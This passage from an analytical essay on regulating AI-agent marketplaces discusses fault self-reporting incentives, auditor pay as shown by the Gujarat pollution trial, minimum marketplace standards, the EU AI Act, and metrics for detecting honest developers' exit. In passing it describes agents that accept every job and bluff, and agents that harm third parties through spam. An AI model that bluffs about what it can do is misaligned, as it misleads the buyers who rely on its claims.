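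The same reasoning applies to reporting faults. Suppose an honest developer discovers that her skill has been sending customers' files to the wrong address. If she has a 30% chance of being caught and the sanction is 400, staying silent costs her 120 on average. If a voluntary report also costs her 400, she is better off saying nothing. But if she can report the fault, pay 50 to repair the damage and keep her deposit, reporting costs her less than staying silent.

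Dishonest developers could abuse the protection for self-reported faults by cheating first and confessing later. The operator can limit this abuse by protecting only faults reported before anyone else finds them, and by requiring the developer to repay all gains and compensate victims. The operator should also look closely at any developer who repeatedly reports the same fault.

Agents need similar protection when they decline a job. Mittal describes a refusal as "honest and useful", because the buyer can go elsewhere. A reputation score that counts refusals as failures would favour agents that accept every job and bluff.

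### Paying the people who check

A test is reliable only if the person who administers it is honest. TRUSTe, for example, had a conflict of interest because its fees came from the websites it approved. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for this kind of conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Because the plants chose and paid the auditors, the auditors had a reason to please them. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

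The trial covered 473 plants over two years, according to the research funder 3ie. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the pollution limit. The plants then reduced their pollution.

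The trial tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. A factory also can't move or change its name as easily as a publisher of skills can. Still, the result is better evidence than theory alone that a regulator can change how firms behave by changing who pays their auditors.

A marketplace could collect a review fee from every publisher, assign reviewers at random and retest a sample of their decisions. Reviewers' bonuses would have to depend on wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals. The problem in Gujarat was leniency, but a reviewer who loses money only by approving a bad skill will reject many good ones to be safe. Mittal adds that reviewers could publish their tests so that others can repeat them, and post deposits of their own.

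### Can one marketplace act alone?

A marketplace can raise its standards even if others don't, provided buyers will pay enough extra to cover honest sellers' costs. Tomašev and colleagues hope buyers will pay this premium for safety certificates, because otherwise the time and computing power spent on safety checks will put careful agents at a disadvantage. But buyers have little reason to pay extra when the agent harms other people, for example by sending spam to strangers. Exploiters banned from one marketplace can also continue on another.

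Bouzoukas proposes a common minimum for marketplaces that sell extensions for agents. They would have to:

- verify publishers and track versions
- state what each extension can access
- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a record of what an extension did
- be able to disable an extension quickly
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and tell the users affected

Most of this work falls on the marketplace, so it shouldn't drive out honest publishers unless the marketplace passes on too much of the cost. Verification is the main exception. Bouzoukas acknowledges that minimum standards can protect large companies from competition if compliance becomes a proprietary badge, but argues that smaller marketplaces could manage these duties. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to depend on a company's size, and warn that powerful interests could capture any central body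 that enforces them.

Marketplaces might also share ban records. This would stop exploiters from moving between them, but it would make wrongful bans more expensive. A ban that costs a developer 100 in one marketplace could cost 300 if two others copied it. Marketplaces should therefore share only records of bans that have survived an appeal or gone unchallenged, and delete those records after a fixed time.

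A common minimum standard covers only the marketplaces that obey it. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that harmful agents have no safe haven, but some marketplaces could still operate outside the rules, as unlicensed sites do in Dutch online gambling, where they take a large share of the market.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of agents

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that it suits conventional AI better than agents that adapt and act for long periods without supervision.

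Most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for certain uses in education or the courts. An agent can do many kinds of work, so its intended use is often unclear. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its documents. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same documents showed that those uses were feasible and foreseeable.

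Providers usually classify their own systems and decide whether the systems comply. This can be difficult even for a provider who wants to get it right. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

In the participation model, self-classification puts the burden on honest providers. Suppose two companies sell similar agents that rank university applicants. One registers its agent as high-risk and pays for the required testing and documents. The other calls its agent a general writing assistant and pays nothing unless a regulator investigates. The draft guidelines make the second company's classification harder to defend, but they don't make anyone more likely to notice it.

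Enforcement is also divided between national authorities, which generally supervise high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. An incident may involve a model from one company, tools from another and a customer's own settings, so it can be hard to establish who was responsible.

The Act also doesn't yet provide the lasting identities that would make re-entry harder. A voluntary code of practice for model developers mentions ways of identifying agents as a possible safeguard but doesn't require them. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, which leaves time to test how they affect honest providers. Until then, marketplaces will have to set most of these rules themselves.

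### Early signs that honest agents are leaving

Bouzoukas proposes that marketplaces publish the percentage of extensions that have verified publishers and clear access statements, and how long the marketplace takes to disable a harmful extension. Both figures can improve while honest publishers leave. If 700 of 1,000 extensions meet the standard, the first figure is 70%. If 200 of the other 300 withdraw because verification is too burdensome, it rises to 87.5%, even though no publisher has done more to comply. An operator can also shorten its response time by disabling extensions on weaker evidence.

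These measures would give earlier and clearer warnings:

| What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Exploiter share in a random audit of all agents, by number and by sales | It rises after a new rule, even if bans rise too |
| Applications that developers start but don't finish | More of them stop at the new step, especially small developers |
| Departures of agents that passed an earlier audit | They leave faster than before the rule |
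| New listings from first-time developers | They fall more than listings from established ones |
| Sanctions reversed on appeal, and the time to reinstatement | Either rises |
| Banned owners found behind new accounts | They return sooner or in greater numbers |
| Former customers who now buy elsewhere | They move to sellers outside the rule |

The audit has to choose agents at random rather than rely on the scanner's flags, because otherwise a change in the scanner would look like a change in the market. It should also use the same test each time, and a person should review the difficult cases.

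Small audits can't reliably detect small changes. Suppose a rule raises the share of exploiters from 10% to 12%. If the operator audits 500 agents before the rule and 500 after it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly a third of the time. With 5,000 agents in each audit, this would happen about once in 600 times. An operator with only a few hundred agents should therefore pay more attention to abandoned applications and reversed sanctions, which it can count in full, and call some of the developers who left.
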